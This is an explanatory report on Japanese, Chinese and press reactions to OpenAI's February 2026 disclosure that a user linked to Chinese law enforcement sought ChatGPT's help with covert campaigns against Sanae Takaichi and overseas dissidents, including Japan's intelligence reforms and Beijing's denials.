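# Reactions to OpenAI's February 2026 report on Chinese transnational repression

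## What OpenAI reported on 25 February 2026

On 25 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that it had closed an account linked to a person "associated with Chinese law enforcement". The user, whom OpenAI did not name, had asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns, online and offline, against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The user had also asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become prime minister of Japan. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), hereafter the February report, describes the case in its last ten pages.

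The reactions in Tokyo, Beijing and Washington, and among the dissidents the user had written about, center on how much documents from a single chatbot account can prove and whether a private AI company should be a source of intelligence about what states do.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines an influence operation as a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it and what they want. Transnational repression is a government's use of threats, harassment or coercion against people outside its borders. The two can overlap. Flooding a hashtag with propaganda from fake accounts is an influence operation, and using the same accounts to try to frighten an exile into silence is also transnational repression. AI companies now use transnational repression as a category of misuse. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, applied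 the term in September 2026 to some of the surveillance work that state-linked users had attempted with its Claude models, according to the anoni.net community's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since February 2024. They are a form of threat intelligence, which is information about hostile actors and their methods, shared so that others can defend themselves. By October 2025 the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). It bans the accounts, shares findings with partners where appropriate, and publishes case studies. In the full October report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025), the company said it looks for patterns in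 a user's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges with the model. Much of the raw material is what users typed, which gives investigators an unusual inside view of an operation, but only of the part that passed through ChatGPT.

The China case was one of seven in the February report. Two others were scams that very likely originated in Cambodia: a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men, and a set of fake law firms that offered to recover money for fraud victims. In another case, accounts probably based in China drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy, offering paid consulting to American state officials and policy analysts. The remaining three were influence operations. One produced comments in Argentinian Spanish about the arrest of an alleged Russian cult leader. Another placed articles on African news sites, many under the byline of an academic, though OpenAI could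 find no credible evidence that this person existed. The third supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), a short news story published the same day as the report, mentioned the scams in its headline and the Chinese case in its text.

In the other three influence operations, investigators matched text that ChatGPT had written with posts and articles they found online. In the China case, they found posts that fitted the user's descriptions, but none of that content appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so the account was valuable mainly for its paperwork.

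OpenAI had reported a similar case in June 2025. Its *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) described Chinese-language accounts that mass-produced social media posts and also drafted internal performance reviews. The reviews described the propaganda work for the writers' bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

### From October to February

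In mid-October 2025, the banned user asked ChatGPT to help design and refine a plan to discredit Takaichi, who had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. She was not yet prime minister, although OpenAI's summary, written months later, calls her "the Japanese prime minister". The user supplied a draft with six elements, most of them meant to turn Japanese opinion against her. ChatGPT refused to advise on it, and the user stopped sending messages for a while.

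At the end of October, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the implementation of what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six elements in the earlier draft, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and mentioned hashtags that the operation claimed to have launched. OpenAI concluded from this that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The company did not say that the model refused this second request, so ChatGPT seems to have edited the status report after declining to help plan the campaign.

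Investigators searched for the hashtags and found small numbers of matching posts from late October onwards. The last dated check on the China case in the February report is from 30 November 2025, almost three months before publication. OpenAI banned the user after discovering the activity, but did not say when. *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter OpenAI sent out on the day of publication, gives the timing only as "recently".

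### What ChatGPT edited, what it refused and what came from other tools

The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, bringing in new ones from time to time. The reports covered many operations besides the one against Takaichi, some of them years old. In *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, CNN reporter Sean Lyngaas wrote that OpenAI compared the user's treatment of ChatGPT to keeping a diary. The comparison fits the regularity of the entries but describes their character less well, since a diary is private and these were reports on the work of whole teams, including at least one monthly report.

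The only request OpenAI described ChatGPT as refusing was for help planning the operation against Takaichi. The people behind that operation apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help, so the February report does not show that the chatbot blocked a campaign of repression.

OpenAI's investigators found memes, videos and posts online that matched the user's descriptions, and judged that OpenAI's own models had probably not produced them. One account on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, had posted five anti-Takaichi cartoons, four of which carried the site's label for AI-generated work. So the campaign probably used an AI model, though nobody has identified which.

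According to the user's status reports, teams systematically used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, content creation and internal documents, mostly through open-weight models that they ran themselves. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer cannot see what users ask of it, refuse their requests or close their accounts. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with three such models. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, are language models from China of the same general kind as ChatGPT. The third, YOLOv8, recognises objects in images and does not generate text, so it would be useful for surveillance but not for propaganda. OpenAI could not confirm the claim, although it had earlier caught users in China trying to use open-weight models to monitor social media.

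Some press coverage combined these two points. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, OpenAI thought that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead "likely using locally hosted Chinese AI models". CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* made the weaker claim that the group had likely prepared the campaign with "a different model". OpenAI's staff may have told reporters something similar, but the company wrote only that the campaign seemed to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's colleagues could therefore have finished the plan without any AI.

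### The scale that the user claimed

The figures that made the February report newsworthy come from the banned user. OpenAI read them in the status reports and usually attributed them with a phrase such as "according to the user". In its own summary, OpenAI used less specific terms.

| | What the banned user claimed | How OpenAI summed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300 operators in the user's own province, with equivalent teams in other provinces | At least hundreds |
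| Accounts | Thousands, many of them fake or working under the operation's direction | Thousands of fake accounts |
| Foreign platforms | Over 300 | Scores |
| Tactics | Over 100 | Dozens |

OpenAI's summary is vaguer than the user's claims about staff, platforms and tactics, and sounds more modest. It is slightly stronger on accounts, because the user counted thousands and called many of them fake, while in the summary all of them are fake. OpenAI did not name the province or agency the user worked for.

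The user also claimed millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, and tens of thousands on foreign ones. OpenAI found material resembling the user's descriptions of various operations on X, YouTube, Reddit, Tumblr, Pixiv and Behance, a site where designers show their portfolios. This range makes the figure of 300 foreign platforms easier to understand, since an operation that posts wherever it can open an account will use many sites. The figure reflects how widely the operators posted but doesn't measure how many people read the posts.

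The user's own figures show low engagement. According to one work update, the user's unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

The hundred or so tactics were grouped by theme, including manipulating narratives, putting psychological pressure on targets and exploiting platform rules. Some were ordinary trolling. Others used a platform's safeguards against the people they are meant to protect. For instance, operators would provoke a dissident into an angry reply and then report the reply as abuse. The user repeatedly stressed the value of combining online work with offline pressure, such as making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. The user wrote that in one case operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States.

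Part of this activity was already known as Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake pro-Beijing accounts that researchers first described publicly in 2019. In August 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, attributed the network to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement", nearly the same words that OpenAI later used for the banned user. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) notes that the FBI has tied some of the network's social media activity to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police authority. The case study also exposed revealscum.com, a website that published personal information about Chinese critics of the government living abroad and called them traitors. Members of the network had used ChatGPT in 2023 to fix the site's code. The banned user described a website that did the same to more than 20 dissidents and referred to it as a "pro-Japan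 exhibition hall", which is the wording, in Chinese, of revealscum.com's logo.

That is a specific connection between the status reports and a network that investigators had followed for years, but it does not make Spamouflage identical to what the user called "cyber special operations". Spamouflage is a label outsiders use for a body of online activity, and the user's programme also included interrogations and posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

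### How Ben Nimmo presented the findings

Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, briefed reporters on a call before the February report came out, as he had for the June 2025 report. In 2023, as Meta's head of threat intelligence, he had announced the attribution of Spamouflage. The German broadcaster DW quoted him at the time calling it the largest covert influence operation known in the world, "though unsuccessful".

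In February 2026 he emphasised how organised the operations were. "This is what Chinese modern transnational repression looks like," he told reporters, according to Lyngaas. He called it "industrialized" and said it went beyond digital activity and trolling. The aim, he said, was to hit the party's critics with "everything, everywhere, all at once". He told Axios and other outlets that the operations were "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", and that the case had revealed a lot about China's strategy.

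Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, made a similar case in the company's newsletter. She conceded that few people had engaged with the posts against Takaichi, but argued that the operation should be judged by its "institutional capacity" rather than by likes and retweets. She described a standing function with provincial teams, which appeared to be part of routine state security practice. The argument has some force, since such an operation can make an exile's life miserable even if few people see its posts. But it relies on evidence that is harder to check. Anyone can look for the posts, whereas the provincial teams and their hundreds of staff are known only from the user's status reports. Baker added that OpenAI could not independently verify every claim in those reports. Nimmo's phrases spread more widely, and the CNN and Axios stories quoted them without that qualification.

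OpenAI briefly returned to the case in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), after a different group of accounts asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at one of the same dissidents. It again described the banned user as "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement".

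## The Japanese government's response

Sanae Takaichi had just become leader of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party when the banned user asked ChatGPT for help against her in mid-October 2025. The Diet, Japan's parliament, elected her prime minister on 21 October. By the time OpenAI published the case, she had won a landslide in the general election of 8 February 2026, and her government was preparing laws to strengthen Japan's intelligence services. The government condemned foreign influence operations within two days of publication. It is less clear whether the disclosure changed the planned laws.

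### The plan against Takaichi

At a public meeting about Inner Mongolia shortly before the banned user's request, Takaichi condemned restrictions on ethnic Mongolians, according to *Digital shadows over Tokyo* (2026), an article on the Nepali news site Khabarhub. The Chinese authorities have expanded Mandarin-only teaching in parts of the region, which critics see as part of a policy of assimilation.

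Only one of the plan's six elements concerned Inner Mongolia. The user wanted to spread positive comments about conditions there. The other five would have worked on Japanese opinion through subjects that had little to do with China:

- **General criticism.** Operators would post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify those of others.
- **Immigration.** They would criticise her stance on foreign immigrants. The user suggested setting up fake email accounts and writing to Japanese politicians in the guise of foreign residents with complaints.
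- **The cost of living.** Fake social media accounts would generate pressure online, and the operators would also try to co-opt local internet users.
- **The far right.** Operators would accuse Takaichi of far-right leanings.
- **American tariffs.** They would stir up anger about the tariffs, so that relations with the United States would distract attention from relations with China.

A Japanese voter who saw a complaint about prices or tariffs would have had no particular reason to suspect a foreign government. The sixth element, praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia, was the most likely to expose the campaign, since few people in Japan would post it spontaneously. It was also missing from the later status report. OpenAI did not say whether the operators had dropped it or only left it out of the report.

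In the status report, the user claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support, but did not name any. Investigators found one of the operation's hashtags, which OpenAI translated as "right-wing symbiont", on memes about two of the five themes. One meme showed a doctored photograph of Takaichi with Mitsuhiro Kimura, who represents the Japanese nationalist group Issuikai. Another was about American beef taking over half of the Japanese market, with a Chinese title above a Japanese caption.

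The hashtag was in awkward Japanese. In November, a more idiomatic version with the same meaning began to appear alongside the same memes. One YouTube channel used both versions on essentially the same video, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the operators had corrected their wording.

OpenAI described emails from invented foreign residents as a suggestion in the draft plan and gave no examples of any. The Washington Examiner's *China's all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* (2026) nevertheless listed flooding political offices with such emails among the things Chinese law enforcement had reportedly done. The later status report had a section on immigration, so operators may have sent some, but nobody has produced one.

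On 7 November Takaichi told the Diet that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a military response by Japan. Accounts that had posted the earlier memes then began criticising her in English over Taiwan. On 19 November, one account called her "one of the most dangerous women in the world" and accused her of threatening to start a war with China. OpenAI connected these posts to the October campaign through the shared memes and hashtags, but did not describe any request about Taiwan from the banned user.

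The banned user was planning to discredit Takaichi about three weeks before she made the remarks on Taiwan to which the Washington Examiner dated Beijing's fury. After those remarks, a Chinese diplomat in Japan threatened to "cut off" her "filthy head". If OpenAI has identified the user correctly, somebody connected with Chinese law enforcement already regarded her as a target before the Taiwan remarks, because of what she had said about Inner Mongolia.

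### What Kihara and Takaichi's office said

Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara is the Japanese government's main spokesman, and he or a deputy normally briefs reporters twice a day. OpenAI published its findings on Wednesday 25 February in the United States, part of which was already Thursday in Japan. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conferences by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2026) lists a deputy named Ozaki for both briefings on Thursday 26 February. Kihara took both on Friday 27 February.

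At the Friday briefing, Kihara said that the "situation threatens the very foundations of democracy", the Washington Examiner reported the next day. According to Khabarhub, he also called foreign influence operations a "national security threat" and warned that they could undermine free elections and a free press. Khabarhub dates the briefing to 27 January, but OpenAI published its findings four weeks later, so that date cannot be right if he was responding to OpenAI.

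Takaichi's office used almost the same language that week about a different set of accounts, which an American think tank had found attacking Takaichi around the February election. When Reuters asked about the think tank's study, her spokesperson spoke of "a national security threat that undermines the very foundations of democracy", mentioned fair elections and press freedom, and said that countermeasures "must be urgently prioritized". The Reuters story, carried by the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, included OpenAI's findings only in its last paragraph.

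The similarity suggests that the government had a prepared answer on foreign influence operations and gave it for each new case. That would also explain why Kihara's language was so strong when hardly anyone had seen the posts that OpenAI found. A continuing effort to interfere in Japanese elections might threaten the foundations of democracy, even though an obscure set of cartoons does not, and Japan had held an election less than three weeks earlier.

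In their quoted remarks, neither Kihara nor the spokesperson mentioned China. The spokesperson referred to "suspicious foreign social media accounts". Japanese officials were more direct that week about measures Beijing had announced openly. When China banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to 40 Japanese companies and other bodies, Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Kei Sato called the blacklists "completely unacceptable and deeply regrettable". Accusing Beijing over the ChatGPT account, by contrast, would have required the government to endorse an American company's identification of an unnamed user. A general warning about foreign interference avoided that.

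The response also fit how Tokyo had been handling the wider dispute. The Washington Examiner described the government as ignoring Beijing's rhetoric when possible and otherwise answering drily. For example, after China warned its citizens of a surge in arrests of Chinese nationals in Japan, Japan replied with a three-line table of police figures that showed no surge.

### How the Japanese press reported it

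The first Japanese reports presented the case as an attack on the prime minister. Jiji Press, one of Japan's main news agencies, opened its article *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* by saying that a "Chinese law enforcement official" had tried to abuse ChatGPT. OpenAI had described the user only as "associated with" law enforcement, so the person could have been a contractor. Jiji also wrote that the official had asked ChatGPT to "post and spread negative comments" about Takaichi, but the user had actually asked it to improve a plan for people to post them.

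Japanese newspapers were already covering Chinese online activity closely. On 23 February, two days before OpenAI published, the Yomiuri Shimbun, the country's largest newspaper, reported on about 3,000 accounts on X that had attacked Takaichi and government policy before the election. The accounts had appeared almost simultaneously, between 19 and 24 January, according to Asia Business Daily's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election*, a South Korean summary of the story. Japan Nexus Intelligence, which analysed the accounts, believed them to be based in China. The Nikkei newspaper reported on another set of suspected foreign operations around the same election.

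These investigations lacked OpenAI's inside view. An analyst looking at X from outside can see that thousands of accounts opened in the same week and push the same messages, but has to infer who runs them. However, the 3,000 accounts reported by the Yomiuri were active during an election campaign, so they were probably the more important discovery for Japanese politics.

In March the Yomiuri published a larger study of Chinese criticism after the Taiwan remarks, conducted with Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that develops AI models and has described the method (Sakana AI, 2026). The system sorted 1.1 million social media posts by narrative instead of by keyword. For instance, it placed a post demanding that Takaichi withdraw her "mistaken remarks" under interference in Taiwan and China's internal affairs, although a search for "Taiwan" would have missed it. Three language models searched the posts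 for important themes. The system then proposed explanations for the patterns, with supporting data, and human analysts chose the explanations that seemed most reliable.

One explanation was that Beijing had waited to settle on a common line before criticising Japan on a large scale. Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*, which also recalled OpenAI's findings, reported that the analysts pointed to a "silent six days" after Takaichi's statement. Weibo accounts affiliated with the Communist Party showed a similar pattern. A Japanese government official told the Yomiuri that decision-making in China was "like a black box" but that there was "no great sense of discomfort" with the analysis, presumably meaning that it seemed plausible.

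A six-day gap is weak evidence of a central decision, because it would also appear if officials in several places had each waited for someone senior to speak first. The Yomiuri's study and OpenAI's findings both describe people in China planning and coordinating criticism of Takaichi. But the banned user's plan was covert and began before the Taiwan dispute, so neither case confirms the other.

### Intelligence laws already in preparation

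On Thursday 26 February, the day OpenAI's findings reached Japan, an LDP committee approved proposals to strengthen the country's intelligence services. Jiji Press reported the approval in *LDP Drafts Recommendations to Strengthen Intelligence Activities*. An LDP official described the plans to AFP on Friday, and Arab News carried the story as *Japan ruling party approves plans to beef up intelligence*. The Washington Examiner dated the approval to Friday, the day of Kihara's statement.

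The committee, chaired by the LDP's policy chief Takayuki Kobayashi, had already drafted its recommendations, so the party was not reacting to OpenAI. Five days before the approval, Jiji Press reported in *LDP Eyes Mandatory Reporting by Foreign Agents in Japan* (2026) that the draft would include a proposal to consider foreign-agent registration, which requires people who work on behalf of a foreign government to report their activities to the authorities. The LDP modeled the proposal on systems in the United States and Britain.

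The main reform was agreed even earlier, in October 2025, when the LDP formed a coalition with the Japan Innovation Party. The two parties agreed to pass a bill creating a national intelligence bureau during the Diet's 2026 session. They also promised to set up a foreign intelligence agency and a body to train intelligence staff by the end of fiscal 2027 (March 2028), and to pass an anti-espionage law promptly. *Japan Eyes Launching New Intelligence Bureau Next July* (2025), a Jiji story carried in English by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, lists these terms. By early December, the government was considering a July 2026 launch for the bureau.

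At the end of November 2025, the government was already preparing a cybersecurity strategy that covered election interference, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Seek Steps on Foreign Threats in New Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025). The draft named China, Russia and North Korea as sources of state-supported cyber threats. On 12 February 2026, less than two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Adnkronos' *Japan Eyes Development of National Intelligence Strategy* (2026) described plans for Japan's first national intelligence strategy.

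| Measure | Position before 25 February 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence council and bureau | Bureau promised in October 2025; launch planned for July 2026 | Law passed on 27 May 2026; bureau launched on 31 July |
| Foreign-agent registration | In the LDP's draft recommendations by 21 February | Party committee approved the recommendations on 26 February; registration proposal on 26 October |
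| Foreign intelligence agency | Promised by March 2028 | LDP recommended stronger collection of intelligence abroad |
| National intelligence strategy | Government planning it by 12 February | Became a task of the new council and bureau |

After the disclosure, the government kept to this timetable. Takaichi received the LDP's recommendations on 3 March, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Proposal from the Liberal Democratic Party's Headquarters for Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Ten days later, her cabinet adopted the bill on the council and bureau and submitted it to the Diet, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Submits Bill to Create National Intelligence Council* (2026). The resulting law followed an existing proposal "with minimal modification", according to *Japan Moves to Centralize Intelligence amid Mounting Strategic Challenges*, a Nippon.com analysis. OpenAI's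 findings therefore seem to have changed very little in the law's content.

They could still have helped to win votes. The LDP had no majority in the upper house, and it needed opposition support to pass the law there on 27 May. Members of the Diet who were unsure about the reform now had a documented plan by a foreign operator to discredit their prime minister. Even so, several of the smaller parties hardly needed persuading. Adnkronos' *Japan Ramps Up Efforts to Enhance Intelligence Capacity* (2026) describes their own proposals:

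- The Democratic Party for the People wanted Japan to set up the legal framework for foreign-agent registration within three years. Its bill also covered "cognitive warfare", meaning the use of false and misleading information to influence how people think.
- Sanseito, a right-wing populist party, proposed a basic policy on counterintelligence and stricter penalties for passing information to foreign governments.
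- The Conservative Party of Japan had promised legislation in its election campaign. It agreed to support the government's budget, and in return the LDP promised to discuss a bill with it.

The first two parties were resubmitting bills from an earlier session. The activity OpenAI described closely matches the cognitive warfare that concerns the Democratic Party for the People, but the party took up the subject before OpenAI published anything about Takaichi.

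The government had enough reasons to act without OpenAI's report, whether or not individual members cited OpenAI in debate. It had promised the reform to its coalition partner, had just won an election by a wide margin, and was in an open dispute with China over Taiwan. The report added a striking example to the case the LDP was already making.

### How the new system works

Before the reform, Japan's intelligence work was spread across several organisations. The Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office served the prime minister's cabinet. The police had a security bureau, the justice ministry had the Public Security Intelligence Agency, and the foreign and defence ministries each had an intelligence service. The new law puts these organisations under the direction of a central secretariat, the National Intelligence Bureau, an enlarged and upgraded version of the existing cabinet intelligence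 office.

The bureau serves a National Intelligence Council of ministers, chaired by the prime minister. Together the two bodies gather and analyse information from ministries and agencies and draw up a medium- and long-term strategy. In February, the LDP recommended giving the bureau the authority to obtain information from other parts of government and giving its head a rank equivalent to that of a parliamentary vice minister. The head's rank matters because the bureau has to get information from large ministries that have their own chiefs and priorities.

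The campaign against Takaichi shows why the government might want a central bureau. Different agencies could easily treat fake accounts, emails to politicians and approaches to influencers as unrelated incidents. A central bureau would be more likely to recognise them as one campaign. It could also give companies such as OpenAI a single place to send their findings.

Coordination among Japanese ministries would not have given Japan access to OpenAI's evidence, however, because the banned user's plan and status report were in the American company's records. *Re-Establishing Japan's Intelligence Capability*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, presents the reform as part of a move towards greater self-reliance and less dependence on the alliance with the United States. In this case, the Japanese public learned of a plan against their leader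 from OpenAI.

### Privacy and oversight

Critics of the reform worry about privacy and the lack of parliamentary oversight. Both concerns have a long history in Japan, where the memory of the wartime political police made people wary of giving the state special powers. In 1985, LDP members introduced an anti-espionage bill, which failed after journalists, lawyers and opposition parties attacked it as a danger to free expression. RUSI thinks the change in public attitudes may historically be the most important part of the reform. It expects the new system to speed up Japanese society's acceptance that national security may require such powers.

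The privacy concern arises from the bureau's central position in government. The police and the Public Security Intelligence Agency hold information about people living in Japan, collected for their own purposes. Once the bureau can call for that information and combine it, officials may learn things about a person that no single agency knew. Foreign influence operations make this harder to limit because the operators pretend to be ordinary citizens, so officials looking for fake Japanese critics of the prime minister will also have to examine many real ones.

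Parliamentary oversight matters because the prime minister chairs the council. In the Takaichi case, the person in charge of the intelligence system was also the target of the campaign. A government in that position has an interest in treating hostile posts as foreign interference, so voters benefit when someone outside the government checks that judgment. The plan's themes included immigration, living costs and American tariffs. Japanese people have every right to criticise their government on these subjects, and many would agree with what the fake accounts said about them.

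The government's best answer is that the May law mainly reorganises existing agencies. On that view, the council and bureau help the prime minister make better use of information the state already holds, and questions about more intrusive measures belong to later legislation. This fairly describes much of the law, but it does not fully answer the privacy objection, which is about what officials can do with existing information once they combine it.

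A few days before the bureau opened, The Sunday Times' *Japan is building its own MI6 after 80 years, but how?* (2026) quoted a commentator who said the government might limit opposition by making clear that its target was foreign intelligence-gathering and not the lives of ordinary Japanese. Most people, the commentator said, would then feel that the matter had little to do with them. This may be good political advice, but it protects ordinary Japanese only if the government keeps to the distinction, and outsiders would need some way to check that it did.

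Christopher Hughes, a professor of international politics and Japanese studies at the University of Warwick, was more sceptical in the same article, saying that the LDP was adept at using its media contacts to create a sense that such laws are necessary. A run of stories about Chinese accounts did appear between the election and the cabinet's adoption of the bill. But the Yomiuri and Nikkei had an obvious reason to investigate interference in an election that had just taken place, and OpenAI publishes reports on misuse from many countries. Hughes's point applies better to how politicians use such stories. A disclosure from an American company helps a party that wants new powers because it looks independent of that party.

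### Foreign-agent registration

RUSI counts the May law as the first of three stages of reform. A proposal for foreign-agent registration followed on 26 October 2026, eight months after OpenAI's disclosure. The idea had been in the LDP's draft before OpenAI published its findings.

Registration would have had little effect on most of the campaign against Takaichi. People running fake accounts from a Chinese province would not register in Tokyo, and Japanese officials could not easily punish them for it. The system could affect people inside Japan who worked for the operators. The banned user's plan included co-opting local internet users, and the status report claimed that the operators had approached Japanese influencers. An influencer who knowingly worked for a foreign government might have to declare it, depending on how the Diet defined an agent and which activities the law covered.

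Even then, the authorities would have to show that the influencer knew who was behind the request. Someone who receives a message from an apparently Japanese account, agrees with it and passes it on is not acting as an agent in any ordinary sense. A definition of "agent" broad enough to cover people whom the operators had deceived would risk also covering academics, journalists and campaigners who have legitimate contacts abroad.

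## The Chinese government's denial

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning rejected OpenAI's accusation on two consecutive days when reporters in Beijing asked about it. She gave no details, and no other part of the Chinese government seems to have commented on the February report. The Japanese government also responded to OpenAI's findings but avoided naming China.

### What Mao Ning said

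Mao first responded on Thursday 26 February, less than a day after OpenAI published its report. "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned," she told a regular news conference, and said she did "not see any basis for this accusation". Vlad Savov quoted her in the Bloomberg story *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*.

On Friday 27 February she rejected the allegations as completely groundless, according to Jiji Press. Jiji paraphrased her, so her exact wording is less certain than on Thursday. If the paraphrase is accurate, she hardened her position slightly, from seeing no basis for the accusation to asserting that there was none. Jiji did not mention any inquiry by the Chinese authorities between the two statements.

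Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Says China Tried to Use ChatGPT to Smear Japanese Prime Minister* credited Bloomberg but gave a looser version of the Thursday answer, quoting Mao as saying that she did not see "any evidence to support such claims". The sentence had probably been translated from English into Korean and back.

### The official transcripts and Chinese media

The Foreign Ministry's English transcript of its Thursday briefing, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026*, covers subjects such as the German chancellor's visit, Iran and North Korea, but contains no question about OpenAI. The transcript for Friday 27 February has none either, although a reporter from Hubei Media Group raised AI, mentioning that China held about three-fifths of the world's AI patents. Mao responded by praising the robots in the Spring Festival television gala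 and the new year videos that people had made with Seedance 2.0, a Chinese AI model. She said innovation "must always be for the people, for good and for all".

The ministry has left questions out of its briefing transcripts before. At one briefing in 2012, 14 of the 18 questions concerned Melissa Chan, an Al Jazeera journalist whom China had just expelled. The transcript included only the other four, AP reported in *China ignores questions on expelled journalist*. AP added that the ministry occasionally omitted sensitive questions without notice or explanation.

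It does include some American accusations, however. The transcript for 25 February, the day before Mao's first answer on OpenAI, includes her response to a US official who had accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests. She called that accusation "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless", very close to what Jiji reported two days later. The ministry may have considered a brief answer about OpenAI too minor to publish. It may also have preferred not to draw attention to an allegation about police campaigns against the party's critics, some of them inside China.

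No reliable record has emerged of mainland Chinese coverage of the February report, commentary on it in state media, a leaked censorship order or a documented deletion. The lack of known coverage is consistent with censorship but does not prove it, because editors in China would probably not need an order to avoid a story about covert police work against dissidents.

### Statements from the Washington embassy

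CNN asked the Chinese embassy in Washington for comment on the February report, but its story did not include a reply. No other Chinese embassy appears to have commented.

OpenAI gave its October 2025 and February 2026 reports very similar titles, so the Chinese embassy's response to the first is easily mistaken for a response to the second. When CNN asked about the October report, embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu said, "We oppose groundless attacks and slanders against China," as Lyngaas and Sciutto reported in *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*. In one case from the October report, a user whom OpenAI considered likely to be connected to a Chinese government entity wanted help with a proposal for a surveillance tool that would analyse the travel movements and police records of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and other "high-risk"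 people. Liu's quoted statement did not mention the tool, but went on to describe China's laws and ethical guidelines on AI.

The embassy responded to OpenAI again in June 2026, when the company published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, its threat report for that month. OpenAI had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One cluster had asked for slogans and cartoons against Donald Trump's trade and technology policies, including a drawing of Trump swinging a hammer at a wall labelled "Global Future". Reuters reported the embassy's reply in *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says*.

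| Date | Speaker | OpenAI report in question | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Liu Pengyu, embassy in Washington | October 2025 | Opposed "groundless attacks and slanders"; described China's AI rules |
| 26 February 2026 | Mao Ning, Foreign Ministry | February 2026 | Not familiar with the matter; saw no basis for the accusation |
| 27 February 2026 | Mao Ning, Foreign Ministry | February 2026 | Completely groundless, in Jiji's paraphrase |
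| June 2026 | Embassy in Washington | June 2026 | Not familiar with the research; opposed "groundless attacks or smears"; said Beijing wanted AI to be "a force for good and for all" |

The response hardly changed between February and June. The embassy claimed unfamiliarity, as Mao had, complained about groundless attacks, as Liu had, and added a phrase about AI that closely resembles Mao's remark on patents. A diplomat could easily be unfamiliar with a report on the day it came out, but the embassy is less likely to have known nothing of OpenAI's research in general, since CNN had already asked it about two earlier reports.

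Chinese spokespeople also use the phrase in response to other accusations. On 11 June, the day after OpenAI's report, an AFP reporter asked about 13 internet domains that American authorities had seized. The authorities said Chinese intelligence had used them to get information from people with US security clearances. According to the Foreign Ministry's transcript, the spokesman Lin Jian repeated Mao's exact words, "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned," then called the "Chinese spy" narrative baseless and accused the United States of spying all over the world. The ministry published that exchange in full. The transcript contains no question about OpenAI, but given the omissions in February, someone may still have asked one.

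The phrase is a standard opening, so it is little evidence of what Mao had read. Unusually, she did not go on to accuse the United States in her February answers, at least as Bloomberg and Jiji reported them.

### What the denials left unanswered

Mao rejected OpenAI's several claims as a group. OpenAI knows from its own records that the ChatGPT account existed, but Beijing could not easily check this. Mao did not say whether Chinese officials use ChatGPT.

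The more serious claim was the user's link to law enforcement. OpenAI had withheld the user's name, province and agency, so Mao had a fair reason not to answer in detail. She could still have denied that Chinese police run covert campaigns against critics abroad, but she did not do so in her quoted remarks.

She also said nothing specific about the people OpenAI had identified as targets. Beijing had no reason to hide its hostility to the policies of Takaichi's government. At the June briefing, Lin Jian said that Japan was "speeding down the path of remilitarization". Governments often criticise one another like this. OpenAI's allegation concerned covert methods, which an official can deny using while standing by every public criticism of Takaichi.

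The banned user described an attempt to get a dissident's social media account taken down using forged documents from a US county court. The user also described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for another dissident. Lyngaas noted that false rumours of that person's death had circulated online in 2023. Mao did not discuss either incident.

She also did not explain the hashtags and memes, which were the easiest part of the case to address because they were public. The ministry could have argued that people with no connection to the Chinese state had posted them, but Beijing offered no alternative explanation. How much the posts prove about the banned user is a separate question.

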